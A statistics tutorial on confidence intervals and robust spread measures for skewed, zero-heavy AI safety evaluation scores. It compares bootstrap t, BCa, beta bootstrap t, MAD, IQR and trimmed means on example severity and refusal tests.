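BCa corrects for skewness by taking different percentiles of the resample means, so its limits always lie within the range of the observed scores. With two scores, a 95% BCa interval is at most as wide as the gap between them, while the 95% t interval, which is exact for normal scores, is 12.7 times as wide as the gap. The *bootstrap t* interval can extend beyond the observed scores because it adds multiples of the standard error to the mean, as Student's t interval does. It estimates these multiples from the data instead of taking them from a table.

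### Resampling the t statistic

For a mean, the steps are these:

1. Calculate the sample mean x̄ and its standard error s/√n.
2. Draw a resample of n scores with replacement, and calculate its mean x̄* and its own standard error s*/√n.
3. Calculate the ratio t* = (x̄* − x̄) / (s*/√n). Dividing by the standard error in this way is called *studentizing*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, sort the ratios, and find their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅.
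5. The 95% interval runs from x̄ − q₉₇.₅ × s/√n to x̄ − q₂.₅ × s/√n.

In the last step, the low percentile of the ratios sets the upper limit, and the high percentile sets the lower limit. This is because a very negative t statistic (x̄ − μ)/(s/√n) means that the true mean μ lies well above the sample mean x̄.

The basic bootstrap also swaps its percentiles, but it falsely assumes that the sample mean's error has the same distribution whatever the true mean is. The bootstrap t instead makes this assumption about the ratio of that error to the estimated standard error, and the ratio's distribution varies much less between populations.

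Two resamples of the severity test show how the method lengthens the correct side of the interval. Suppose one contains the scores 1, 2 and 3 once each but omits the 10. Its mean is 0.15, which is 0.25 below the sample mean of 0.40, and its standard error is only 0.09, so t* is −2.7. Another contains the 1, 2 and 3 once each and the 10 twice. Its mean is 0.65, which is also 0.25 from the sample mean, but its standard error is 0.36, so t* is only 0.7, about a quarter of the size. Large negative values of t* raise the upper limit, extending the interval towards the long tail.

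The skewness formulas in earlier sections come from an Edgeworth expansion, which starts from the normal distribution and adds correction terms for skewness, kurtosis and so on. Hall's *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* suggests that the resampling in the bootstrap t implicitly estimates the first of those terms, so the analyst gets the correction without calculating skewness. This makes the bootstrap t second-order accurate, like BCa. In Hesterberg's simulations, described earlier, it met the strict one-sided criterion with about 100 exponential scores, fewer than half as many as the skewness-adjusted t needed.

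The bootstrap t method is older than BCa. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, recount that Efron suggested it in 1979, that poor numerical results reduced its appeal, and that Hall's theoretical work revived it. They also list its drawbacks. It needs a standard error for every resample, which is easy to compute for a mean but can be slow for other statistics. Its result depends on the scale the analyst uses, and it can be numerically unstable and produce very long intervals.

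The bootstrap t interval needs fewer resamples than BCa when scores are very skewed, because it always uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its ratios. For the severity test, about 15,000 resamples are enough, compared with 340,000 for BCa.

### Hall's coverage formulas

Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared seven bootstrap methods and judged the bootstrap t and BCa the most promising. The comparison includes large-sample formulas for the error in two-sided coverage. For a 95% interval, each has the form

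coverage − 95% ≈ (0.117/n) × (a × K + b × γ² + c)

where γ is the skewness of the scores and K their excess kurtosis. The table gives the three constants, with the row for Student's t that Owen added in 2025. The last two columns apply the formulas to ten exponential scores, for which γ² = 4 and K = 6, and set the results beside the coverage that Owen found by simulation.

| Interval | a (kurtosis) | b (skewness squared) | c (constant) | Formula, n = 10 | Simulation, n = 10 |
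|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | 0.14 | −2.12 | −3.35 | 82.2% | – |
| Student's t | 0.14 | −2.12 | 0 | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Percentile | −0.72 | −0.37 | −3.35 | 84.3% | – |
| BCa | −2.63 | 3.11 | −3.35 | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Bootstrap t | −2.84 | 4.25 | 0 | 95.0% | 94.2% |

The constant c, which measures narrowness, is −3.35 for methods that ignore the uncertainty in the standard deviation. This lowers their coverage by about four percentage points at ten items. The bootstrap t avoids this loss because it calculates each ratio with that resample's own standard deviation, so the ratios vary as Student's t does. This explains most of its advantage over BCa here.

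The formulas predict coverage to within a percentage point for both bootstrap methods, but their predictions for Student's t are too low. The factor in front should be 2φ(1.96)/n, or 0.117/n, where φ is the standard normal density. Owen's paper on Student's t gives this factor, and it follows from the derivation. The later paper with the simulations omits the 2, which halves every predicted error and would make BCa's predicted coverage 91%.

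Exponential scores also happen to suit the bootstrap t. The kurtosis and skewness terms in its coverage formula cancel when K is about 1.5 times γ², and for exponential scores the ratio is exactly 1.5. For lognormal scores with a log variance of 1, K is 111 and γ² is 38, so the kurtosis term dominates, and with 18 scores the formula gives a coverage of −4%. For the population modelled on the severity test, K and γ² are both about 26, and with 40 prompts the formula gives 106%. Both values are impossible, so the formula, which is an expansion meant for large samples, is of no use in either case.

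In *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025), Owen recalls that the bootstrap t was "very effective" for small samples in his 1988 simulations, which used 3 to 20 observations. For the milder distributions, Hall's formulas at 18 observations came close to the average coverage in simulations with 16 to 20 observations, but they did not for the lognormal distribution.

### Owen's simulations

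Owen's 2025 study again covered samples of 2 to 20 observations, because methods differ most and theory is least useful at those sizes. Owen drew 10,000 data sets of each size from each of seven distributions and calculated every bootstrap interval from 2,000 resamples. All the methods were applied to the same data sets, so none benefited from easier samples.

For normal scores, the bootstrap t's coverage was close to the nominal 95%, and its intervals were only slightly longer than Student's t intervals, which are exact in that case. BCa noticeably under-covered even for normal scores. For exponential scores, the bootstrap t's coverage was slightly below 95%, while coverage for Student's t and BCa was well below 95%.

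The ranking reverses when the distribution has heavy tails but no skewness. On a symmetrical distribution with infinite kurtosis, Student's t was the best method by far. The ordinary bootstrap t under-covered, and BCa's coverage barely exceeded 90% with 20 observations. This is consistent with the constants in Hall's table, which show that kurtosis slightly raises the coverage of Student's t but lowers that of the bootstrap t.

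A much larger comparison, *Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators* (L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023), found the same reversal in a real application, numerical integration. It computed 1,000 nominal 95% intervals with each method on each of 2,400 problems, and counted a method as failing on a problem if fewer than 927 of the intervals contained the true value. The bootstrap t failed on 81 problems and Student's t on three. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) attributes this to the nearly symmetrical errors in such problems, and still describes the bootstrap t as ordinarily a very good method for non-normal data. Severity scores are far from symmetrical, so the reversal is not a reason to prefer Student's t for them.

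The lognormal and count distributions are the most relevant of Owen's distributions, because severity grades have a long tail and many tied values. For lognormal scores, Student's t and BCa severely under-covered, and nearly all the bootstrap t versions also under-covered. The versions that can leave items out of a resample entirely had the best coverage.

For counts, leaving items out instead made some intervals infinitely long. Owen used a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 and a more skewed geometric distribution in which 63% of values are 0. With the Poisson counts, at least one of the ordinary bootstrap t's 10,000 intervals was infinitely long at every sample size up to 19. With the geometric counts, this happened at every size tested.

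### Resamples made only of zeros

An infinite interval comes from resamples whose scores are all equal. In such a resample, s* is 0, so the ratio t* is minus infinity if the resample mean is below the sample mean. With continuous scores, this requires drawing the same item every time, which has probability n^(1−n), or one in a billion with ten items. With severity grades, drawing only zeros is enough.

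If k of n items have nonzero scores, each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/n, so a whole resample consists of zeros with probability

(1 − k/n)ⁿ

The upper limit depends on the 2.5th percentile of the ratios. If more than 2.5% of resamples are all zeros, that percentile is minus infinity and the upper limit is infinite.

| Nonzero scores among 40 | Resamples that are all zeros | Upper limit |
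|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | infinite |
| 2 | 12.9% | infinite |
| 3 | 4.4% | infinite |
| 4 | 1.5% | finite |

The threshold is about the same for larger tests. When n is large, the probability that a resample is all zeros is close to e⁻ᵏ, which falls below 2.5% only when k exceeds 3.7. A test with 1,000 prompts and three nonzero scores still has an infinite upper limit, because 5% of its resamples are all zeros. The refusal test would need four harmful outputs among its 50 to have a finite upper limit. At a true rate of 2%, the bootstrap t interval is infinite in 62% of such tests and a single point at 0 in another 36%, so it is useless for yes-or-no scores when one outcome is rare.

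The severity test has four nonzero scores and just escapes. All-zero resamples make up the lowest 1.5% of its ratios. The next 1.6% come from resamples with 39 zeros and the response graded 1. These have a mean of 0.025 and a standard error of 0.025, so

t* = (0.025 − 0.40)/0.025 = −15

The 2.5th percentile falls in this group, so the upper limit is 0.40 + 15 × 0.263, or 4.3. The bootstrap t interval is 0.04 to 4.3, compared with 0.08 to 1.45 for BCa.

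The mildest nonzero grade therefore determines the upper limit, which can move in the wrong direction. If the response graded 1 had been worse and received a 2, the mean would have risen to 0.425, but the upper limit would have fallen from 4.3 to 2.4. If the response graded 10 had been harmless, the model's record would have been better, but only three nonzero scores would have remained and the upper limit would have been infinite.

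The number of resamples matters near these jumps. With the 2,000 that Owen used, about one run in 20 on the severity test would by chance put the 2.5th percentile in the next group of ratios and give an upper limit of 3.0. With 10,000 resamples, this almost never happens.

How the software treats infinite ratios matters far more. Owen keeps them, reasoning that an infinite interval shows that the method is unsuitable at that sample size. Code that discards them would lower the severity test's upper limit from 4.3 to 3.0. For the version without the 10, it would give an upper limit of 0.61 instead of infinity. The printed result would not show that the software had dropped 4.4% of the resamples.

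#### Cutting the interval at the top of the scale

Because no response can score above 10, the true mean cannot either, so evaluators can replace an infinite upper limit with 10 without losing coverage. For the version without the extreme response, the interval then runs from just above 0 to 10. That interval does not overstate the precision, but it adds almost no information beyond the grading scale.

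Such results would be common. In the population modelled on the severity test, each prompt has a 10% chance of a nonzero score, so 41% of evaluations with 40 prompts have one, two or three nonzero scores. In all of these, the upper limit is infinite before cutting and 10 afterwards. The interval then extends far enough to contain any plausible mean, and would count as a success in a simulation. High coverage on scores like these is therefore weak evidence for the method unless the study also reports how often the interval covers nearly the whole scale.

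### Weights that never reach zero

An ordinary resample weights each item by the number of times it was drawn, which is 0 about 36% of the time. Owen avoids these zeros by drawing positive weights instead. The resample mean and standard deviation are then weighted, and the other steps stay the same. If every item has positive weight, the standard deviation is positive and the ratio is finite, unless all the original scores are equal.

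For correct coverage in large samples, the weights must be independent and have a mean and variance of 1. Second-order accuracy also requires a skewness of 1, which the ordinary bootstrap's counts approach as n grows. The *Bayesian bootstrap* draws positive weights from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. Bootstrap t intervals with these weights covered the true mean for only 89.4% of the samples of ten exponential scores.

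Owen's main proposal, the *beta bootstrap t*, draws each weight as four times a value from a Beta(½, 3/2) distribution. These weights lie between 0 and 4, and their mean, variance and skewness are all exactly 1. Their density rises without limit near 0, so about a fifth of them are below 0.1. A resample can therefore nearly omit an extreme item, which produces the large negative ratios, but it can't omit one completely. A similar method, the *power bootstrap t*, draws slightly more weights near 0 and usually gives slightly longer intervals. It is not second-order accurate, though its coverage in small samples was sometimes better than that of the beta bootstrap t.

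With ten exponential scores, the beta version's intervals covered the true mean 93.1% of the time and had an average length of 1.52, compared with 94.2% and 1.87 for the ordinary bootstrap t. Their lengths also varied less. With 10 to 20 Poisson counts, they covered the true mean slightly more than 95% of the time.

The table compares upper limits for the severity test. The figures for the beta bootstrap t come from numerical approximation.

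| Interval | Severity test | Without the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| BCa | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Beta bootstrap t | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Bootstrap t | 4.3 | infinite |

The beta limits are somewhat higher than BCa's, and a better test result now gives a lower limit. Without the 10, the limit of 0.6 is still above 0.40, the true mean of the population modelled on the test.

A finite limit can still be too large to be useful. Owen proved that the expected squared ratio is finite if the data contain at least three distinct values, as the severity test does, or two distinct values that each appear at least three times. The refusal test meets neither condition, because its scores are all 0 except for a single 1 from its one harmful output. The beta bootstrap t gives this test an upper limit of about 52%, compared with 10.65% from the exact binomial method. If all the scores are 0, every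 version of the bootstrap t returns the single point 0.

The lognormal results are also evidence against positive weights. Omitting items entirely gave the best coverage for very long tails but infinite intervals for tied values. Severity grades have both features, so Owen's simulations do not show which kind of weight suits them. The beta version is more practical because it returns a usable limit, but its coverage on such scores could be well below 95%.

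### Coverage against length

No method has exactly 95% coverage for the mean of a small, skewed sample, so evaluators have to weigh coverage against length. Owen points out that no accepted rule says how much extra length is worth one more percentage point of coverage. The results for ten exponential scores illustrate the difficulty:

| Method | Coverage | Average length | Winkler score, 95% | Winkler score, 99% |
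|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap t | 98.8% | 4.70 | 4.77 | 5.04 |
| Bootstrap t | 94.2% | 1.87 | 2.22 | 3.62 |
| Power bootstrap t | 94.0% | 1.62 | 1.98 | 3.40 |
| Beta bootstrap t | 93.1% | 1.52 | 1.94 | 3.59 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 | 1.96 | 4.50 |
| Bayesian bootstrap t | 89.4% | 1.23 | 1.90 | 4.58 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 | 1.92 | 4.95 |

The double-or-nothing version gives each item a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability. In this table, methods with higher coverage also have longer intervals, so no method is better than another on both coverage and length.

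The *Winkler score* is the length of the interval plus a penalty when the interval misses the true value, so lower scores are better. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end of the interval. The Bayesian bootstrap t scores best with this penalty, although it misses more than twice as often as it should. Raising the penalty to 200 times the distance, as in the score for 99% intervals, favours the power version. Statisticians designed the score for predicting random quantities, where honest forecasts minimise it. That justification does not apply here because the true mean is a fixed number.

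Another approach scores an interval by giving a fixed reward if it contains the true value and subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of length. Owen recounts a paradox, due to James Berger, in which a strange procedure outperforms Student's t on normal data under this score. The procedure reports the usual interval unless the sample standard deviation is very large, in which case it reports a single point, because the penalty for a long interval would exceed the reward. In a safety evaluation, the standard deviation is largest when the sample contains a severe response, so this procedure would report no uncertainty for the most concerning samples.

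In Owen's judgement, the ordinary, power and beta versions of the bootstrap t are reasonable for ten exponential scores, while Student's t and BCa have unacceptably low coverage and the double-or-nothing intervals are unreasonably long. Canty, Davison and Hinkley defend long intervals in a published comment on DiCiccio and Efron's paper. They simulated 1,600 samples, each of 20 pairs of measurements, and estimated a measure of the pairs' joint spread. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 94.1% of the time with the bootstrap t and 89.3% with BCa. They argue that the bootstrap t covers better because it can produce long intervals.

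Whether a limit is too low or too high matters more for a safety decision than for a general score. An upper limit on harm that is too low can lead a company to release a model that does more harm than it believes, while one that is too high can lead to more testing or a delayed release. Only the upper limit matters for this decision. In simulations by Canty and colleagues, upper limits that should have been too low 2.5% of the time were too low 4.4% of the time with the bootstrap t and 8.4% with BCa.

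A longer interval also matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a developer has promised a mean severity below 1. With the severity test's scores, the t interval's upper limit of 0.93 would support the claim, while BCa, the beta bootstrap t and the ordinary bootstrap t would all leave it unproven. The difference between upper limits of 1.45 and 4.3 would not matter here. If the promise were a mean below 2, the choice of method would decide the outcome, because BCa and the beta bootstrap t would support the claim and the ordinary bootstrap t would not.

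Evaluators who make a safety claim from a few dozen severity grades have good reason to prefer the beta bootstrap t to BCa. Its upper limit is moderately higher, and in Owen's simulations its coverage was much closer to 95%. They should name the method and the threshold before grading the responses, because the limits for a single data set can range from 0.93 to 4.3. If only one to three responses have nonzero scores, the ordinary bootstrap t gives no upper limit below the top of the scale.

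## MAD and IQR as measures of spread for skewed scores

Student's t and the bootstrap t both multiply the sample standard deviation, and in the severity test a single response accounts for 86% of the squared deviations used to compute it. Robust measures of spread depend much less on any one score. The most common are the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the interquartile range (IQR). In *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings*, Bernstein (2025) quotes Peter Huber's description of the MAD in his 1981 textbook as "the single most useful ancillary estimate of scale". Both measures describe the typical scores in a skewed sample well, but in a harm evaluation the typical score is 0.

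### Definitions and breakdown points

The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, and the IQR is the distance between the two quartiles:

MAD = median( |xᵢ − median(x)| )

IQR = 75th percentile − 25th percentile

Suppose five tasks take 2, 4, 5, 9 and 60 minutes. The median is 5 minutes. The distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 4 and 55, and their median, the MAD, is 3 minutes. The quartiles are 4 and 9, so the IQR is 5 minutes. If the longest task took 600 minutes instead of 60, neither measure would change, but the standard deviation would rise from 25 to 266 minutes.

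The *breakdown point* of a measure is the largest share of scores that could take arbitrarily large values without making the measure arbitrarily large too. In large samples it is 50% for the MAD, 25% for the IQR and 0 for the standard deviation. The MAD's breakdown point is slightly lower in small samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) gives it as (n − 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. With 40 items, 19 scores could be arbitrarily large without making the MAD arbitrarily large.

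Analysts usually rescale both measures to match the standard deviation of normal scores. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, because 0.6745 is the 75th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The MAD of normal scores is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations and the IQR is twice that, which gives the two conversions:

scaled MAD = 1.4826 × MAD

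scaled IQR = IQR / 1.349

### Spread, standard error and the precision of a spread

Two reports on the severity test could give "0.40 ± 1.66" and "0.40 ± 0.26" and both be correct. The 1.66 is the standard deviation, which measures how much responses differ from one another. Adding prompts does not shrink it, because the model's responses do not become more alike. The 0.26 is the standard error of the mean, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. MAD and IQR also measure how much responses differ, so a MAD or IQR after a ± sign does not directly show how far the sample mean may be from the true mean.

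A measure of spread also has sampling error. With 40 normal scores, the standard deviation is typically off by about 11% and the scaled MAD by 18%. The MAD is less precise because it uses less of the information in the data. Its *efficiency* for normal scores is 37%, which means a MAD from 100 items is about as precise as a standard deviation from 37. Akinshin (2022), in *Quantile absolute deviation*, notes that Carl Friedrich Gauss mentioned the MAD in 1816 and dismissed it for this reason.

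The MAD's disadvantage disappears when scores are skewed. *Confidence intervals for median absolute deviations* (Arachchige and Prendergast, 2019) gives a large-sample formula for the MAD's sampling variance. For 40 exponential scores, the formula implies a typical error of 23% for the MAD, compared with 22% for the standard deviation. For lognormal scores with a log variance of 1, the corresponding figures are 25% and 84%. This stability helps someone who wants to know the MAD but not someone who needs the standard deviation, because the two measures no longer match when scores are skewed. The next section covers intervals for the MAD.

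### How skewness breaks the constants

The exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has its median at 0.693. To find its MAD, v, set the probability of a score within v of the median to one half:

½eᵛ − ½e⁻ᵛ = ½

The solution is v = ln(1.618), or 0.481, so the scaled MAD is 0.71, while the standard deviation is 1. To match the standard deviation, the multiplier would have to be 2.08 for exponential scores and 3.61 for the lognormal scores. Both distributions have a long tail that greatly increases the standard deviation, but the MAD depends only on the half of the scores nearest the median.

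Some analysts replace s with the scaled MAD in the standard error, hoping to protect an interval for the mean from outliers. The last two columns of the table show the coverage that the interval x̄ ± 1.96 × spread/√n approaches as the number of items grows.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Scaled MAD | Scaled IQR | Coverage with MAD | Coverage with IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
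| Exponential | 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 84% | 89% |
| Lognormal | 2.16 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 58% | 67% |

Adding more items does not fix these intervals. As the sample grows, the t interval's coverage rises towards 95%, but for lognormal scores the MAD version's coverage settles at 58% because its standard error stays less than half as large as it should be. The central limit theorem still applies to the sample mean, but it uses the ordinary variance, which includes the tail's contribution.

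### Spread of exactly zero

In the severity test, 36 of the 40 scores are 0, so the median and both quartiles are 0. The IQR is therefore 0, and so is the MAD, because most scores are at distance 0 from the median. An interval for the mean based on either measure would be the single point 0.40, although four responses were harmful and one received the worst possible grade.

The MAD is 0 whenever more than half the items have the same score. The IQR is 0 when the tied scores span both quartiles. Half the items can be enough if the tie is in the middle of the distribution, but zeros at the bottom of a severity scale have to make up about three quarters of the sample. Akinshin calls the smallest share of tied scores that can reduce a measure to 0 its *degenerate point*. This is 50% for the MAD and the IQR and 100% for the standard deviation, which is 0 only if every score is the same. For counts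 that follow a Poisson distribution, the MAD is 0 at any mean below 0.69.

With yes-or-no scores, the two measures carry almost no information about spread:

| Share of harmful outputs | Standard deviation | Scaled MAD | Scaled IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For binary scores, the MAD is 0 at every rate except exactly 50%. The IQR is 1 when the rate is between 25% and 75%, and 0 outside that range. In the refusal test, both are 0 whether there was one harmful output or none.

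The measures are also unstable near these thresholds. Suppose a model is harmless on 75% of prompts and every harmful response is graded 4. With 40 prompts and the most common way of calculating quartiles, the IQR will be 0 in 44% of evaluations and 4 in 42%, and one or two prompts can determine which value it takes. Bernstein gives the example of counting the coin flips needed to get heads. The answer is 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the median of a large sample is about equally likely to be either, and slight contamination of the data can change it from one to the other. The median's 50% breakdown point guarantees only that it will not become enormous, so it doesn't prevent this change.

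Bernstein's remedy is to average over bands of scores. The *stabilized quartiles* are the means of the scores between the 12.5th and 37.5th percentiles, the 37.5th and 62.5th, and the 62.5th and 87.5th. They move smoothly in the coin-flip example. In the severity test all three are 0, because the scores are 0 up to the 90th percentile. Akinshin's remedy is the *quantile absolute deviation*, which replaces the median distance with a higher percentile of the distances. Akinshin recommends two versions, using the 68th and 86th percentiles, and both are also 0 in the severity test.

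No adjustment of this kind can work on such scores. A measure is robust because the most extreme scores have little effect on it, but in the severity test the most extreme 10% of scores contain all the harm. A percentile high enough to reflect the harmful responses would depend on them, so it would lose the robustness that was the reason for using it.

Arachchige, Prendergast and Staudte (2019), in *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation*, argue that the mean and standard deviation have no natural interpretation for skewed distributions. They study the IQR and the MAD, each divided by the median, as alternatives to the standard deviation divided by the mean. These ratios are easy to interpret for working times, since every task takes some time, but both are 0/0 for the severity test, so they are no more useful there than the IQR and MAD alone.

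### Correction factors for small samples

Even with normal scores, 1.4826 × MAD underestimates the standard deviation on average when there are few items. Park and colleagues measured this bias by simulating ten million normal samples of each size up to 100. Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation*, repeated the simulation with up to a billion samples per size and got nearly identical multipliers for correcting the bias. The last column below shows the standard deviation of the scaled MAD across samples as a percentage of its average, calculated from the variances that Park and colleagues report.

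| Items | Bias of 1.4826 × MAD | Corrected multiplier | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.7% | 1.62 | 37% |
| 20 | −4.1% | 1.55 | 26% |
| 30 | −2.7% | 1.52 | 21% |

The correction is worth making because it takes no extra effort, and software increasingly includes it. For example, a package on R-universe, a repository for the statistical language R, added corrected MADs in March 2026. The correction matters most when analysts average the MADs of many small groups, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. For a single evaluation, the bias is small compared with the random error, even at ten items.

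All of these multipliers assume normal scores. At ten items the corrected multiplier is 1.62, well below the 2.08 required for exponential scores even in large samples, and less than half the 3.61 for the lognormal scores. A corrected MAD described as "unbiased" can look more trustworthy than it is, because the term refers to normal data. When the MAD is 0, the scaled MAD is also 0, whichever multiplier is used.

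### Sn, Qn and separate MADs for each side

Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two alternatives to the MAD in 1993. Both start from the distances between pairs of scores instead of the distances from a centre. Analysts can therefore use them without assuming that scores spread equally in both directions. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics program, gives the first as

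Sₙ = 1.1926 × medianᵢ( medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| )

One measure of spread takes the median distance from each score to the others, then the median of those medians. Qₙ is about 2.22 times the lower quartile of the distances between all pairs of scores. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) studies a general version of Qₙ that allows any percentile, and puts the original's efficiency for normal scores at 82%. The Shamos estimator, which Park and colleagues also examined, uses the median of the pairwise distances.

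| Measure | Breakdown point | Efficiency, normal scores | Exponential scores, true value 1 | Severity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.66 |
| Scaled IQR | 25% | 37% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Shamos | 29% | 86% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Scaled MAD | 50% | 37% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Sₙ | 50% | 58% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Qₙ | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0 |

The efficiencies are large-sample values, and Akinshin (2022), in *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators*, warns that those of Sₙ and Qₙ are noticeably lower in small samples. Higher efficiency also does not make a measure more accurate on skewed scores. Of the measures with a 50% breakdown point, Qₙ is the most efficient but also the furthest from the true standard deviation of exponential scores. It is based on the lower quartile of the distances between pairs of scores, and many of these distances are small because exponential scores cluster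 near 0.

Ties also make the pairwise measures fail. In the severity test, 630 of the 780 pairs consist of two zeros, so 81% of the distances are 0. Qₙ falls to 0 when a quarter of the distances are 0, which happens once about half the items have the same score, the same threshold as for the MAD.

Another way to allow for skewness is to calculate one MAD from the scores at or below the median and another from those at or above it. For exponential scores, the lower MAD is 0.41 and the upper one is 0.69, reflecting the right skew. For continuous scores, the two MADs are the distances from the median to the two quartiles, so they add up to the IQR. They describe asymmetry near the middle of the distribution but not the length of the tail.

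For severity grades, the upper MAD depends on how the analyst treats scores equal to the median. If those scores count on both sides, the upper MAD for the severity test is 0. If only scores above the median count, the upper group is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its MAD is 2.5. That value gives some indication of how bad the harmful responses were, but it comes from four responses, and listing the four grades would be clearer.

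### Removing outliers by MAD

Analysts often use the MAD to decide which scores to discard. A reader's comment on Real Statistics' *Harrell-Davis Quantiles* states the usual rule, which keeps scores within

median ± 2.5 × 1.4826 × MAD

or uses 3 in place of 2.5. With normal scores, the wider version discards only 0.3% of valid data. With skewed scores it discards far more, all of it from the long tail. It removes 5.9% of exponential scores and lowers their mean from 1 to 0.82. It removes 9.7% of the lognormal scores and lowers their mean from 1.65 to 1.13. In Akinshin's example of a very heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, the limits contain only 82.4% of the population. None of the discarded scores in these examples is an error.

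Discarding the tail lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, so a standard interval then calculated from 100 exponential scores would typically run from about 0.68 to 0.96 and miss the true mean of 1. Because it is narrower, it would also look more precise than the interval from the full data.

In the severity test, the MAD is 0, so both limits are 0 and every nonzero score lies outside them. The rule removes all four harmful responses and leaves 36 zeros, whose mean and margin of error are both 0. In the refusal test, it removes the one harmful output. In the earlier example of 20 tasks, the MAD is again 0 and the rule removes the one task that saves 16 hours, so the mean saving falls from 57.5 minutes to 10 minutes.

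Some software avoids a MAD of 0 by setting a minimum value for it. The minimum then determines which responses count as outliers. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a median of 1, a minimum of 0.5 and a multiplier of 3 would keep the responses graded 1 and 2 and discard those graded 3 and 10.

### Extreme scores that are errors

The argument for robust measures is much stronger when an extreme score did not come from the model. A grader may type 100 instead of 10, or the *harness* (the software that runs the evaluation) may hang and record a five-minute task as taking nine hours. Such scores are not part of the population whose mean the evaluators want to know, and they can greatly inflate the standard deviation.

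Park and colleagues simulated ten groups of five normal measurements with a standard deviation of 1, then added 50 to a single measurement. They used the average of the groups' spreads to estimate three standard deviations, for which the correct answer is 3. The ordinary standard deviation gave 9.3 on average and the corrected MAD gave 3.1. With no corrupted measurement, however, the mean squared error of the corrected MAD was 2.6 times that of the corrected standard deviation.

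Real measurements have the same difficulty. Bernstein helps run eBACS, a project that times cryptographic software on many computers. An incoming network packet can interrupt a computer and inflate a timing, so the project reported medians and quartiles instead of means from the outset. In 2025 Bernstein announced a switch to stabilized quartiles, because the timings of some programs jump close to a quartile. Evaluators who time AI agents on tasks face similar interruptions, and the median and IQR are sensible summaries if they want to know how long a typical run takes.

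Arachchige and Prendergast apply the MAD to gene activity in 25 normal and 25 tumour samples. For one gene, the ratio of the two groups' variances was 6.5, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.7, but two outliers accounted for nearly all the difference. The squared ratio of the MADs was 1.0. They prefer the MAD ratio because it matches the spread of most of the data. This is reasonable if the study is about most of the data. In a safety evaluation, however, most responses are harmless, and two extreme results out of 25 could be the main finding.

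We can't tell from the data alone which case applies. Akinshin shows how outliers inflate the standard deviation with an example in which 95% of values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% from one with a standard deviation of 49. The standard deviation of the whole is 11, and the scaled MAD is 1.06. If these were evaluation scores, 1.06 would be close to the right answer if the 5% were harness failures, but the right answer would be 11 if they came from the model's own behavior.

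Someone therefore has to read the responses. A MAD rule can help choose which ones to read first. In the severity test it would pick out four, which another grader could check in minutes. Evaluators should correct or remove a score only when they find an error, keep the rest however extreme, and report the mean with and without these changes. They should also regrade a random selection of the zeros. Checking only the high scores finds mistakes that made the model look worse than it is, but misses harmful responses that a grader marked 0.

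## Intervals for medians, trimmed means, MADs and IQRs

Medians, trimmed means, MADs and IQRs calculated from a few dozen scores are estimates, so each needs an interval. A *trimmed mean* is the mean of the scores left after discarding a fixed share at each end. The long tail of skewed scores has little effect on these four statistics, so their intervals often work well but reveal little about rare, severe harm.

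### Typical scores and expected harm

The median of the severity test is 0. The 25% trimmed mean, which discards the ten lowest and ten highest of the 40 scores, is also 0. Even trimming 10% from each end gives 0, because it removes the only four scores above 0 (1, 2, 3 and 10). *Promptception* (2025) uses 10% trimming to keep extreme values from dominating its comparisons of multimodal models. That may be sensible for accuracies, but on these severity grades it removes all evidence of harm.

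The difference between these quantities and the mean does not disappear as the sample grows. The first two rows of the table give population values, and the last two give the values for the earlier examples.

| Scores | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | 25% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Lognormal, log variance 1 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Severity test | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
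| 20 tasks, minutes saved | 57.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With 100 scores from an exponential distribution with mean 1, a 95% interval for the median typically runs from about 0.50 to 0.89. This is a good interval for the median, but it usually excludes the mean, and larger samples make that more likely.

The median is the right target for the length of a typical agent run, and robust summaries also suit benchmarks where one task would dominate the mean only because of its units. The mean is the right target for expected harm, total cost or total time saved.

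### An exact interval for a median

An interval for the median can have guaranteed coverage however skewed the scores are. Suppose the scores are independent and continuous, with no ties. Each score then falls below the population median with probability ½, whatever the distribution's shape, so the number that do, K, is binomial with n trials and p = ½.

Sort the scores and take the interval from the jth lowest to the jth highest. It misses the median only if fewer than j scores lie below it or fewer than j lie above it, so its coverage is

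1 − 2 × P(K ≤ j − 1)

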